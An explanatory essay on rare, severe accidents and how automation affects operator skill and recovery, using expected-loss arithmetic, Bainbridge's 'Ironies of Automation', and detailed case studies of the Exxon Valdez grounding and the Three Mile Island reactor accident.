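# Low-probability high-consequence accidents and how automation changes them

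## What a low-probability high-consequence accident is

A low-probability high-consequence accident is one that is very unlikely in any one operation or year but does very great harm when it happens. Examples include core melts in nuclear reactors and the grounding of a loaded oil tanker such as the Exxon Valdez. Daniel Koshland, a biochemist who edited the journal *Science* from 1985 to 1995 (National Academy of Sciences, *Daniel Edward Koshland Jr*, 2024), wrote about them under this name in 1989. They are difficult to manage because nobody can measure their frequency well and because the people whose job is to stop them get almost no practice. Automation means a machine or program doing work, including control and decisions, that a person did before. When automation makes failures rarer, it makes their frequency harder to measure and gives people even less practice at stopping them, even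 if it also makes the work safer.

### Expected loss and the frequency-severity curve

Risk combines how likely an event is with how much harm it does. The simplest way to combine the two is expected loss, which is each event's probability multiplied by the harm it does, summed over all events considered. If three events have yearly probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and do harm h₁, h₂ and h₃, the expected loss per year is p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃.

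Suppose that accidents at a quarry kill one worker every year. A dam in the same valley fails once in 10,000 years on average and kills 10,000 people when it does. The expected loss from each is one death a year. By this measure, a government should worry equally about both and spend its safety money wherever the same amount prevents more expected deaths.

One can dispute that. Ten thousand deaths in a day would overwhelm every hospital in the region and might destroy a town as a community, while the same number spread over 10,000 years would do neither. Expected loss reflects this difference only if the analyst counts the extra damage as well as the deaths. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment in public life, proposes the looser rule of staying alert to possible disasters, including improbable ones. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how to weigh likelihood against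 harm, which anyone with a limited budget needs to know.

Analysts plot the frequency of possible accidents against their severity on a curve. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* describes an idealised version in which each point gives an event's death toll and probability. The curve mostly slopes downwards because more severe events tend to be less probable, though curves for real situations are more jagged. Low-probability high-consequence accidents lie in the right-hand tail. If both axes are logarithmic, so that each step multiplies by ten, all points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line that falls one step for every step to the right. The quarry and the dam lie on the same line, four steps apart.

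The "PRA" in that title stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use to estimate such a curve for a real plant. *Science and Its Limits*, a chapter on what regulators can and cannot know, explains how it works for reactors. Analysts list the sequences of malfunctions and human mistakes that could make the whole system fail, such as a pump failing to start, a valve not closing, or an operator confusing "on" with "off". They estimate the probability of each sequence, partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, and then estimate the damage separately. The result is the probability per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) of a consequence of a given size.

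Norman Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 brought the method to public attention. The worst accident it considered had a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year and would cause an estimated 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 early illnesses, as well as delayed cancers. Multiplying the probability by the early deaths gives an average of about three deaths per million reactor-years. A reader given only that average could not tell that the accident would kill thousands of people at once.

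For the same reason, a low probability is no evidence that the harm will be modest. In *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, Clarke argued that severity varies independently of probability, in response to oil industry representatives who kept stressing how unlikely a major spill was. His argument is consistent with the downward slope of the curve, which describes a whole population of accidents, most of them small. A planner preparing for one particular accident needs to know how bad that accident would be.

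### Why experience teaches so little about rare accidents

Someone who works at the quarry for 30 years will see about 30 deaths, enough to show which tasks kill people and whether a new rule has helped. Someone who works at the dam for 30 years has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰, or about 0.3%, of being there when it fails, so about 99.7% of such careers pass without a failure. If the dam were ten times as dangerous, with one failure in 1,000 years, about 97% would still pass without one. An engineer who sees no failure in 30 years therefore has almost no evidence about which failure rate is correct.

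According to *Risk Within Reason*, people have great difficulty telling a risk of one in 10 million from a risk of one in 100,000 by intuition, although the second is 100 times as large. The paper adds that even scientists may fail to see how much more they would gain by dealing with the larger risk.

An accident that is rare for an operator may still be fairly common for an industry. Legal Planet's *The Odds of Failure* (2010), a post on that year's oil rig blowout, gives the hypothetical example of an accident that happens once in 8,000 years at any given rig. With 800 such rigs, the industry would expect one every ten years. The same arithmetic applies to reactors. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on risk management, reports that reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. Meshkati (1991), in *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological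 Systems’ Accidents*, cites a count of 436 nuclear power plants in operation at the end of 1989. If each had only just met that standard, core damage would have been expected at one of them about once in 23 years. Most operators would still have retired without seeing it, and would have known about core damage only from accidents at other plants.

Pooling the record of a whole industry helps, but evidence still accumulates slowly. *Science and Its Limits* considers light-water reactors, the most common type, which had run worldwide for about 1,500 reactor-years without a core melt since the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the true rate were one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of a run this long without a melt would be 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%, so the record rules out a rate that high with only 78% confidence. To reach 95% confidence that the rate is below one in N, an industry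 needs about 3N reactor-years without an accident. Rasmussen's median estimate for a core melt was one in 20,000 reactor-years. Confirming that from experience alone would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 120 years of operation by 500 reactors.

Rasmussen thought his estimate might be wrong by a factor of about ten in either direction. The accident at Three Mile Island came after only 700 reactor-years, and at his median rate the chance of a core melt that early was between 3% and 4%. In hindsight, most of the discrepancy arose because the reactor differed from those he had studied. That is a reasonable defence of his arithmetic, but it also shows the method's weak point, since no analyst can be certain of having listed every accident sequence that matters.

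Engineers can learn more from the accident record by studying near misses. *The fair reward problem* (2019) argues that where accidents are rare, their absence is a poor and noisy measure of performance. Nuclear engineers therefore look at precursors, which are hazardous conditions that could have led to core damage. They use the plant's risk model to calculate how likely each condition was to end in damage, and they treat a higher probability as a nearer miss. The industry has had few real accidents but hundreds of precursors worth counting. However, each probability depends on the model, so precursor analysis leaves out any accident sequence that the model omits.

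None of this gives the person in the control room any practice. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) reviews research on organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. It accepts that people cannot learn from experience how to handle failures this rare. Such organisations instead rotate people between jobs, retrain them repeatedly, and have them practise combining familiar procedures in unfamiliar ways to become good at improvising. This takes time and money, and in most years it has no visible result.

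### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Engineers often respond to human unreliability by automating the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined what this leaves for the operator to do. She wrote mainly about process industries, where automatic controllers hold a continuous process steady, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties. These are monitoring (watching the automated system to notice when it fails) and takeover (assuming control after it has failed).

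Taking over a process requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. Experienced manual operators move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, which is called skill decay, so a former expert who has spent years watching a controller may now perform like a beginner. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and correcting it will require unusual actions and more than ordinary skill.

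Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They forget classroom teaching if they don't practice what they learned. An operator also needs time to build an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Bainbridge also warned that the apparent success of the plants of her day depended on monitoring by former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

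Bainbridge thought that people could not do the job of monitoring. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, an effect now known as the vigilance decrement. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more variables, the person cannot check each decision as it happens. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so the readings look normal until the controller can correct no further.

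This led Bainbridge to her best-known conclusion, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators of a plant that hardly ever fails can't learn on the job as they would in a plant with frequent alarms, so their employer has to provide the experience artificially, usually on a simulator. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She saw no useful role for human takeover in failures that develop within a few seconds. In her view, the response to these must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build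 the process.

Other writers on industrial accidents described the operator's position similarly. Meshkati wrote that the operator of a large plant has become mainly a passive monitor who must turn into an active controller in an emergency. Freudenburg (1992), in *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, observed that engineers often respond to lapses of human attention by creating such monitoring jobs, although people may generally have difficulty staying attentive in them. He pointed to research on aircraft carriers, which he called limited, that suggested most people do better when the system requires them to stay alert, even if this causes some strain. Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and it reports no experiment of its own. She wrote about what happens after automation fails, and did not claim that automation makes accidents more common.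 Whether automation makes the whole system safer also depends on how often it fails and how much harm a failure does.

### The claim as a product of three quantities

All of this fits into one line:

expected loss per run = probability of failure × probability that a failure becomes harm × size of the harm

The probability that a failure causes harm depends on recovery, which means stopping a failure before it becomes an accident. If people recover 95% of failures, the other 5% cause harm. The claim to test is that automation lowers the probability of failure, raises the probability that a failure causes harm, and in some settings raises the size of the harm. Expected loss could then rise or fall, depending on how large each change is.

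In an invented example, a manual operation fails once in 1,000 runs, and its operators recover from 95% of the failures. The automated version fails once in 100,000 runs, but its operators are out of practice and recover from only 50%.

| Per million runs | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 10 |
| Failures that people recover | 950 | 5 |
| Accidents | 50 | 5 |
| Chance that a failure ends in an accident | 5% | 50% |

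Each failure of the automated system is ten times more likely to end in an accident, but accidents still fall tenfold. An investigator who studied only the accidents would find out-of-practice operators taking over badly, and might conclude that automation had been a mistake, because the accidents it prevented would not be among the cases studied.

In this example, automation also gives operators less practice at handling failures. If 100 operators share the million runs every year, each deals with ten failures a year under manual operation, or 300 in a 30-year career. Under automation, each deals with one failure every ten years, or three in a career.

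In this example, poor recovery alone cannot cancel the gain from automation. Even if operators of the automated system recovered from no failures, there would be ten accidents per million runs, a fifth of the manual figure. Failures have become 100 times rarer, while the chance that a failure causes harm can rise at most twentyfold, from 5% to 100%. Automation can increase accidents if manual operators were extremely good at recovery. If they had recovered from 99.9% of failures, there would have been one accident per million runs before automation and five after it.

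There is no such limit on how much the harm can grow. If an accident costs $1 million under either system, the expected loss per run is $50 for manual operation and $5 for automated operation. If automation raises the cost of an accident to $10 million, its expected loss is also $50. With any larger increase, the automated system has the higher expected loss. Automation might bring such an increase by allowing a larger plant, or by running so fast that damage builds up before anyone can stop it.

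It might also do so through correlated failure, the failure of many units at once from one shared cause. Suppose one program runs ten machines and a fault in it stops all ten together. If each machine still fails once in 100,000 runs and people still save half of them, the expected number of lost machines does not change. The losses come in rarer and larger batches, further to the right on the frequency-severity curve. Expected loss rises if one operator cannot attend to ten machines at once, or if losing ten together does more than ten times the harm of losing one. If the operator can save only one machine in each batch, 10 million machine runs would produce ten batches with nine machines lost in each. That is 90 lost machines, compared with 50 if the machines failed separately and 500 under manual operation. Automation would still cause less expected harm than manual operation unless losing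 nine machines together did more than 50 times the harm of losing one.

The case for following Bainbridge's advice about training depends on how much harm each accident does. By the same figures, raising recovery from 50% to 95% would prevent 4.5 accidents per million runs in the automated system and 450 in the manual one. If accidents in both systems are equally harmful, maintaining recovery skills in the automated system brings one-hundredth of the benefit per run, even though its supervisors need more training because they get so little practice on the job. A manager who looks only at frequency will cut that training and can cite these figures to justify it. The benefit per run is equal when an accident in the automated system does 100 times as much harm as one in the manual system.

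All these results also depend on an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000 runs. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the automated system has 50 accidents per million runs and is no safer than the manual one. Rasmussen allowed for the same margin of error, a factor of ten, in his core-melt estimate.

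## The Exxon Valdez: how years without an accident weaken precautions

Tankers had carried crude oil out of Valdez, Alaska, more than 8,700 times in 12 years without a major disaster when the Exxon Valdez left port on the evening of 23 March 1989. It ran aground less than three hours later. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission's *Details about the Accident* (1990), from the state's official inquiry, concludes that this record had made the people who ran and regulated the trade complacent. They had gradually weakened the precautions meant to catch ordinary human mistakes.

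### The night of 23–24 March 1989

The ship was 987 feet long and carried 53 million gallons of oil. It left the terminal at 9:12 p.m. with a local pilot to guide it through the narrow harbour entrance. The captain, Joseph Hazelwood, had been drinking in town that afternoon. He left the bridge for about an hour and a half, although Exxon required two of the ship's officers on the bridge in the narrows. He returned shortly before the pilot left at 11:24 p.m.

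Outgoing and incoming tankers used separate lanes through Prince William Sound. Hazelwood radioed the Coast Guard's traffic centre in Valdez that he would probably move into the inbound lane to avoid floating ice. The centre agreed, as it knew of no traffic there. He changed course twice and did not report the second change, which pointed the ship due south at about 11:39. The helmsman said Hazelwood also told him to engage the autopilot, which holds a ship on a set heading. Nobody had told the traffic centre that the ship would go beyond the inbound lane, but at 11:47 it crossed the lane's far edge at about 12 knots and continued towards Bligh Reef.

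The other officer on the bridge was the third mate, Gregory Cousins. *A Gordian Knot* (Roberts and Moore, 1992), an analysis of the organisations involved, reports that Cousins learned that the autopilot was on only when the helmsman mentioned it at the end of his shift. It describes using the autopilot in confined waters without telling the third mate as extremely inconsistent with normal practice. At 11:52 the crew started a computer program that would raise the engine to full sea speed over 43 minutes. Hazelwood discussed with Cousins where to turn back towards the lanes, then went below at about 11:53.

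Cousins had to turn late enough to avoid the ice but early enough to miss the reef. Around midnight the lookout reported that the light marking the reef was off the right-hand side of the bow, when it should have been on the left. Cousins took the ship off autopilot and ordered right rudder, but the ship did not turn as he expected. Roberts and Moore describe a delay of six minutes before he and the new helmsman reacted to the ship's failure to turn. At 12 knots a ship covers 1.2 nautical miles in that time. He ordered more rudder, then hard right rudder, and was on the telephone warning Hazelwood when he felt the first shock. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission puts the first shock at 12:04 a.m.

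Investigators never established why the ship was so slow to turn. Roberts and Moore mention speculation that the autopilot was still engaged. They also describe a simulation showing that the helmsman could have moved the rudder to 10 degrees and soon afterwards mistakenly let it slip back to four or five, which Cousins might not have noticed.

The reef tore open eight of the 11 cargo tanks. About 10.8 million gallons of oil, a fifth of the cargo, escaped and fouled more than 1,000 miles of shoreline. The spill could have been much larger. Hazelwood ran the engine until 1:41 a.m. trying to free the ship, although the chief mate had told him at 1 a.m. that it would not be stable without the reef's support.

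### Fatigue, crew size and the traffic centre

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, sent its conclusions to Exxon's chairman in September 1990. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1990), the NTSB estimated that Cousins might have had only five or six hours of sleep in the previous 24, whereas Exxon claimed nearly ten. He was also working past the end of his watch to let the tired second mate sleep. The investigators thought the importance of the turn should have helped Cousins resist fatigue for a short time, but that sleep could still have overcome him whenever he relaxed.

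His tiredness was a predictable result of how Exxon staffed the ship. Loading occupied the chief mate for so long that the other two mates had to cover his watches in port, working six hours on and six hours off. Tankers therefore tended to go to sea with tired officers, just when they had to navigate the most confined waters. The Coast Guard had set the ship's minimum crew when its planned route was the long run to Panama. From the end of 1988 the ship sailed to California instead, and union officials said those passages were too short for the crew to recover. Exxon also rated employees partly on their willingness to work overtime.

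Exxon argued that modern automated ships could sail with fewer people without any loss of safety. The Exxon Valdez had 20 people aboard, and the company planned to reduce its standard crew to 16 on fully automated diesel vessels by 1990. The NTSB found no apparent safety justification for Exxon's reduced crews. The ship's automated cargo equipment removed some of the work, but deck officers still had to spend many hours supervising loading. The ship also had too few sailors to keep a continuous lookout, so the position routinely went unattended when the sailor on duty had another task or took a break.

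The traffic centre might have caught the error from shore, since the ship was outside the lanes for about 17 minutes before it struck. Freudenburg cites press reports that the Coast Guard had cut its radar staff in Valdez from 60 to 36 since 1984, fitted less powerful radar and shortened the distance over which it tracked ships. He adds that the staff on duty that night were not watching the radar they had. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB there's Exxon Valdez blame for all* reports that the official probable cause included the Coast Guard's failure to maintain an effective traffic service, failures by Cousins, Hazelwood and Exxon, and the lack of effective pilotage. Better radar alone might not have been enough. Roberts and Moore point out that the centre mainly gave advice, and ask what it could have done if the ship had ignored a warning.

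### The spill plan and what was ready

Alyeska, the consortium of seven oil companies that ran the pipeline and terminal, was responsible for the first response to a spill. Its plan for Prince William Sound was 248 pages long, about two-thirds of them maps and equipment lists. Clarke, who interviewed officials in Alaska in July 1989, found only two spill scenarios in it, one of 4,000 barrels and one of 200,000, both smaller than the roughly 260,000 barrels the Exxon Valdez lost. State regulators had insisted on the larger scenario, and Alyeska's planners introduced it by stating that such a spill was highly unlikely.

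| | Alyeska's 200,000-barrel scenario | What happened, according to Clarke |
|---|---|---|
| Floating barriers (booms) around the ship | Within 5 hours | About 35 hours after the grounding |
| Equipment barge | Ready to go | Its boom had been unloaded; reloading delayed it by 10 hours |
| Chemical dispersant | No arrival time given (9 to 17 hours in the smaller scenario) | 4,000 gallons on hand, nearly 500,000 needed |
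| Weather | Calm | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles per hour |
| Agencies | Fully coordinated | Disputes over who was in charge |

The planners had assumed nearly ideal conditions and expected clean-up crews to recover half the oil at sea and another 15% from the shore. The weather was good for the first two days, as they had assumed, but the response still failed. Clarke contrasted this planning with practice in the nuclear and airline industries, where operators rehearse emergencies in simulators.

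A faster response might not have helped much. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission reports that 5.8 million gallons had escaped within three and a quarter hours, so more than half of the spill would already have been in the water even if Alyeska had met its five-hour deadline. Clarke doubted that any amount of boom could have contained a slick that size. If he was right, the plan was not only badly carried out but also falsely reassured the regulators, who had approved it as an acceptable response to a catastrophic spill.

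Clarke explained this by what he called a disqualification heuristic, the habit of filtering out evidence of danger while giving weight to evidence of safety. A Coast Guard vice-admiral who believed the system was perfect replied "That's impossible" when he heard of the grounding. Clarke also thought large organisations were too tied to their routines to improvise. For several days no agency protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, although Alyeska had promised in its smaller spill scenario to surround it with boom within six hours. Local fishermen eventually protected the hatchery themselves, with boom they bought from as far away as Japan and Europe.

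### The atrophy of vigilance

Freudenburg argued more generally that even an organisation strongly committed to safety will normally become less vigilant over time, a process he called the atrophy of vigilance. He described three mechanisms.

The most familiar reason precautions weaken is that crews become complacent and bored. A crew entering icy waters for the first time is alert, but nobody can stay that alert on every voyage for years. Each safe trip also seems to confirm that the danger is small, and people take more comfort from such a record than it justifies. By the statistical rule given earlier, 8,700 safe voyages show with 95% confidence only that disasters happen less often than once in 2,900 voyages. At the rate of traffic from Valdez, that could still mean a disaster about every four years.

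Safety work also has no visible product, because nobody can point to a disaster that a radar watch or a spill team prevented. When managers need to save money, they protect what they regard as the organisation's main function, such as loading tankers quickly, and cut what seems peripheral. They may even take a close call as proof that the existing precautions work. They can therefore keep cutting until an accident shows that they have gone too far.

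Freudenburg's remaining mechanism is displacement, in which departments gradually come to pursue their budgets and procedures instead of their original purpose. Emergency work suffers most because it is the least routine. Alyeska's drills before the spill had gone badly, and the organisations involved did not act on the warning.

Freudenburg drew vigilance as a line that jumps after each accident and then declines until the next. The line was a sketch of his reasoning, not a plot of measurements. The events around the Exxon Valdez fit it fairly well. In 1976 a state study called for double-hulled tankers and tug escorts past Bligh Reef, and both the Coast Guard and Alyeska rejected it. After the accident, international regulators tightened their requirements for double hulls, according to UK P&I Club's *The Grounding of the Exxon Valdez*, an insurer's summary. There are also signs of weak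 monitoring long afterwards. WorkBoat's *NTSB finds serious flaws Coast Guard VTS system* describes a study of six major accidents since 2009 in waters monitored by Coast Guard traffic centres. Investigators found that the centres should have acted in all six, but six accidents cannot show whether monitoring had improved after 1989 and then declined again.

Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, offer a related explanation that does not require a long safe record. They compare groups in which an analyst can predict how many people will die, though not which ones, with groups whose members will probably all survive but might die together in an unlikely disaster. They argue that the second kind of group usually gets less protection even when the expected number of deaths is the same, partly because common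 methods tend to underestimate low probabilities and partly because decision-makers may have rational incentives to act as though the probability were lower than it is.

A safety measure that prevents ten road deaths every year saves as many lives on average as one that prevents an accident with a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people. But an official who pays for the second measure and stays in the job for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it has saved anyone. An official who cancels it has the same chance of leaving with money saved and no deaths to explain. This incentive to cancel exists even when officials are careful and understand the odds.

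Lipsitch and his colleagues see no ethical reason for the difference. They add that deaths which are unpredictable for one decision-maker may be predictable across a country or the world. Oil spills were also predictable at that scale. According to Clarke, the world could expect at least one spill of more than 7.5 million gallons every year. Lipsitch and his colleagues were writing about human lives, and the grounding killed nobody, although four people died in connection with the clean-up. But their argument also extends to the fisheries and the native communities that depended on the Sound, since they too would suffer only if an improbable event occurred.

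### Individual fault and cost-cutting

Hazelwood and Cousins made serious mistakes. Hazelwood left Cousins, an inexperienced officer, alone, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Alaska Spill Probe Concludes* reports that he knew Cousins was not certified to pilot the ship there. The official finding of probable cause blamed alcohol for Hazelwood's failure to provide a proper watch. But in 1990 a jury cleared him of operating the ship while intoxicated and convicted him of negligently discharging oil, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Exxon Valdez oil spill*.

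These faults explain why the ship was in danger that night, but not why nobody else corrected the error. A rested second officer, a pilot who stayed aboard past the reef or an attentive radar operator could each have noticed that the ship was off course. The NTSB thought that a second officer on the bridge might have prevented the grounding. Hazelwood was partly responsible for that officer's absence, since Exxon's rules already required one, but other people had cut back the pilotage and radar years earlier. In the terms of the previous section, the decline in precautions had removed chances to recover from the failure.

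Deliberate cost-cutting is harder to separate from the atrophy of vigilance. Exxon defended its smaller crews as an economic decision, and critics accused it of manipulating overtime records to justify them. Clarke accepted that greed mattered but thought it could not explain everything, because public bodies with no oil profits to protect had been lax too. The Coast Guard had reduced its monitoring, and Alaska's environmental regulator had approved Alyeska's plan. But public bodies also have budgets, so their laxity is weaker evidence against a financial motive than it seems. State spending cuts after oil prices fell in 1986 had reduced the regulator to a four-day week.

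The dates of the cuts provide a better test of Freudenburg's account. Alyeska disbanded its dedicated spill team in 1982 and the radar cuts began in 1984, both after years of safe voyages, which fits the account. But the Coast Guard shortened the distance over which pilots guided departing tankers in 1978, only a year after the pipeline opened, and the proposal for double hulls dates from before any oil had flowed. Those decisions came too early to be explained by a long safe record, and cost or convenience probably explains them. Most plausibly, the organisations wanted to save money from the start, and each year without a spill made further savings easier to defend.

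### What automation contributed

Automation played a smaller part in this accident than the autopilot might suggest. As far as investigators could establish, the autopilot held the course it was given, and the engine program raised the speed as ordered. The ship could hit the reef without either of them failing. Cousins also knew before he began the turn that the autopilot was on. If it stayed engaged by mistake, he would have lost minutes that he badly needed, but the evidence that it did is speculative. Freudenburg (1991) suggests in *Organizational Management of Long-Term Risks* that the grounding might not count as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for one that arises from unforeseen interactions in a complex system. The ship was off course near a reef marked on every chart.

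Automation contributed to the accident mainly by giving Exxon a reason to employ smaller crews. The resulting fatigue and shortage of lookouts made an error more likely and harder to catch. Exxon could have automated the same work and kept a fourth deck officer, as it once had on many of its ships, so most of the blame lies with the decision to cut staff.

It may also have affected the size of the harm. According to figures cited by the Alaska Oil Spill Commission, tankers in the 1950s needed a crew of 40 to 42 to carry about 6.3 million gallons. The Exxon Valdez carried about 17 times as much oil per crew member, and it spilled more oil than one of those older ships could hold. Larger ships also need fewer voyages to move the same amount of oil, so they have fewer chances to run aground. Whether this made tanker accidents rarer depends on the grounding rate per voyage in each period, which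 neither inquiry set out to compare.

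## Three Mile Island: training for failures that someone had foreseen

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned down the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing its water. They were licensed and reacted quickly, but their training had taught them to worry about too much water in the system. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

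### The accident of 28 March 1979

The reactor heated water that circulated under high pressure in a closed loop. In the steam generators, this water heated a separate supply, the feedwater, which boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure in the loop high enough to stop the reactor water from boiling. The tank normally held about 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it.

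At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97% power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The trouble probably started in the equipment that purified the feedwater, where water had leaked into the air system that worked the valves. The same leak had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam and water. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive decay still produced about 6% as much heat as before.

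The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of what the loop could hold, escaped through the valve and a drainage line.

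A second fault distracted the crew. Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but a valve on each of their two lines was closed, so no water reached the steam generators. A maintenance tag hid one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. An operator, Craig Faust, opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The President's Commission judged that this delay added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome.

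More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Faust later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind. Even in normal operation, the panel was a poor guide to trouble. A shift supervisor testified that it had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started two high-pressure injection pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the loop. The water level in the pressurizer kept rising. Two or three minutes later the other operator at the panel, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon afterwards the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so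 the level there rose further while the core was losing its cooling. The operators responded by draining more water from the loop.

Over the next two hours they had several other signs of a leak.

| Time | Sign | How the crew responded |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F | The shift supervisor put it down to leftover heat from the valve's opening |
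| 4:11 | Alarm for high water at the bottom of the containment building | They later stopped the pumps removing the water, since they did not know where it came from |
| 4:20 | Neutron count in the core above normal | They did not recognise it as a sign of steam |
| After 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water | They shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 to protect them |

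At 6:22 the crew finally closed a backup valve behind the relief valve. Witnesses disagreed about why. The reactor manufacturer's representative recalled asking about the valve by telephone shortly after six. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Closing the valve stopped the leak, but nobody restored full injection for almost another hour, and the President's Commission could not explain the delay. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water, and parts of it probably reached 3,500 to 4,000°F. The pumps did not fully cover the core again until about 10:30.

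The inquiry estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the reactor could be repaired, and higher if it could not. The accident did much less harm to the public. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, and one projection was an average of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. The main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress.

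### Why reducing the cooling looked right

The operators thought the system was about to "go solid", meaning that water would fill the whole loop, including the pressurizer. Without a cushion of steam, pressure is hard to control and the equipment may be damaged, so instructors had taught the crew to avoid this. The crew had no gauge that showed directly how much water was in the reactor vessel, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer.

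During normal operation this was a reasonable guide, because level and pressure usually rose and fell together. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and later said he had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low. With a valve open at the top of the pressurizer and steam forming in the reactor, the tank could fill while the rest of the loop emptied.

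The operators could not have practised for this. Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, also provided part of their training. Its simulator could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, and its exercises did not include accidents with several failures at once. The operators had also received no specific training in the danger of water boiling in the core.

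The President's Commission found that Three Mile Island's trainees scored above the national average in their licensing examinations and that the training programme met the standard of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. But that standard was low, because a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still qualify if their overall average was high enough.

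Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite Three Mile Island as an accident that happened because operators followed their instructions. This fairly describes the decision to reduce injection, but the crew did not follow all their instructions. One emergency procedure treated a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open, and another required them to close the backup valve at 130°F. The pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks, apparently because of a slight leak. Managers had let the plant keep running with the backup valve open, so the crew had learned on the job to disregard the reading that would have revealed the fault.

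The sociologist Charles Perrow explained such mistakes more generally. According to Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a summary of his 1984 book, he argued that people given ambiguous information form a tentative picture of what is happening. If the first results fit that picture, they forget that it was tentative, and later evidence against it seems merely puzzling. At Three Mile Island, the water level kept rising after the injection pumps started, as it would have in a loop that was filling up.

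The injection pumps started on time, and the President's Commission concluded that they would have prevented core damage even with the relief valve stuck open. Bainbridge wrote about operators taking over from a broken controller, but here the operators overrode a safety system that was working. Automation made core damage less likely by providing a defence that needed no human action, but it could not protect the core from people who misunderstood the state of the plant.

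Designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which equipment must handle automatically because people cannot react in time. They gave much less thought to small leaks, which develop slowly enough for operators to intervene and either help or make things worse. An NRC official testified that his colleagues had regarded the operator as "a force for good" whom they could safely leave out of their calculations.

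### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the high-pressure injection. The consequences were not serious because the reactor was at only 9% power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes.

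The operators at Three Mile Island could have learned from this that a rising level with falling pressure may mean a leak, and that they should then leave injection running. In a memorandum 13 months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send operators clear instructions, because the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core. An NRC official gave a similar warning in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the same problem and sent his report to Babcock & Wilcox that April. The company took nine months to reply, and neither it nor the NRC warned the plants.

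Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers about those failures. Of the ten cases including Three Mile Island, only one led to a badly damaged core. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the initial failure was fairly common and that failure to recover from it was rare. One of the earlier failures occurred at the same Three Mile Island reactor about a year before the accident. Afterwards the utility fitted the panel light that later misled the crew.

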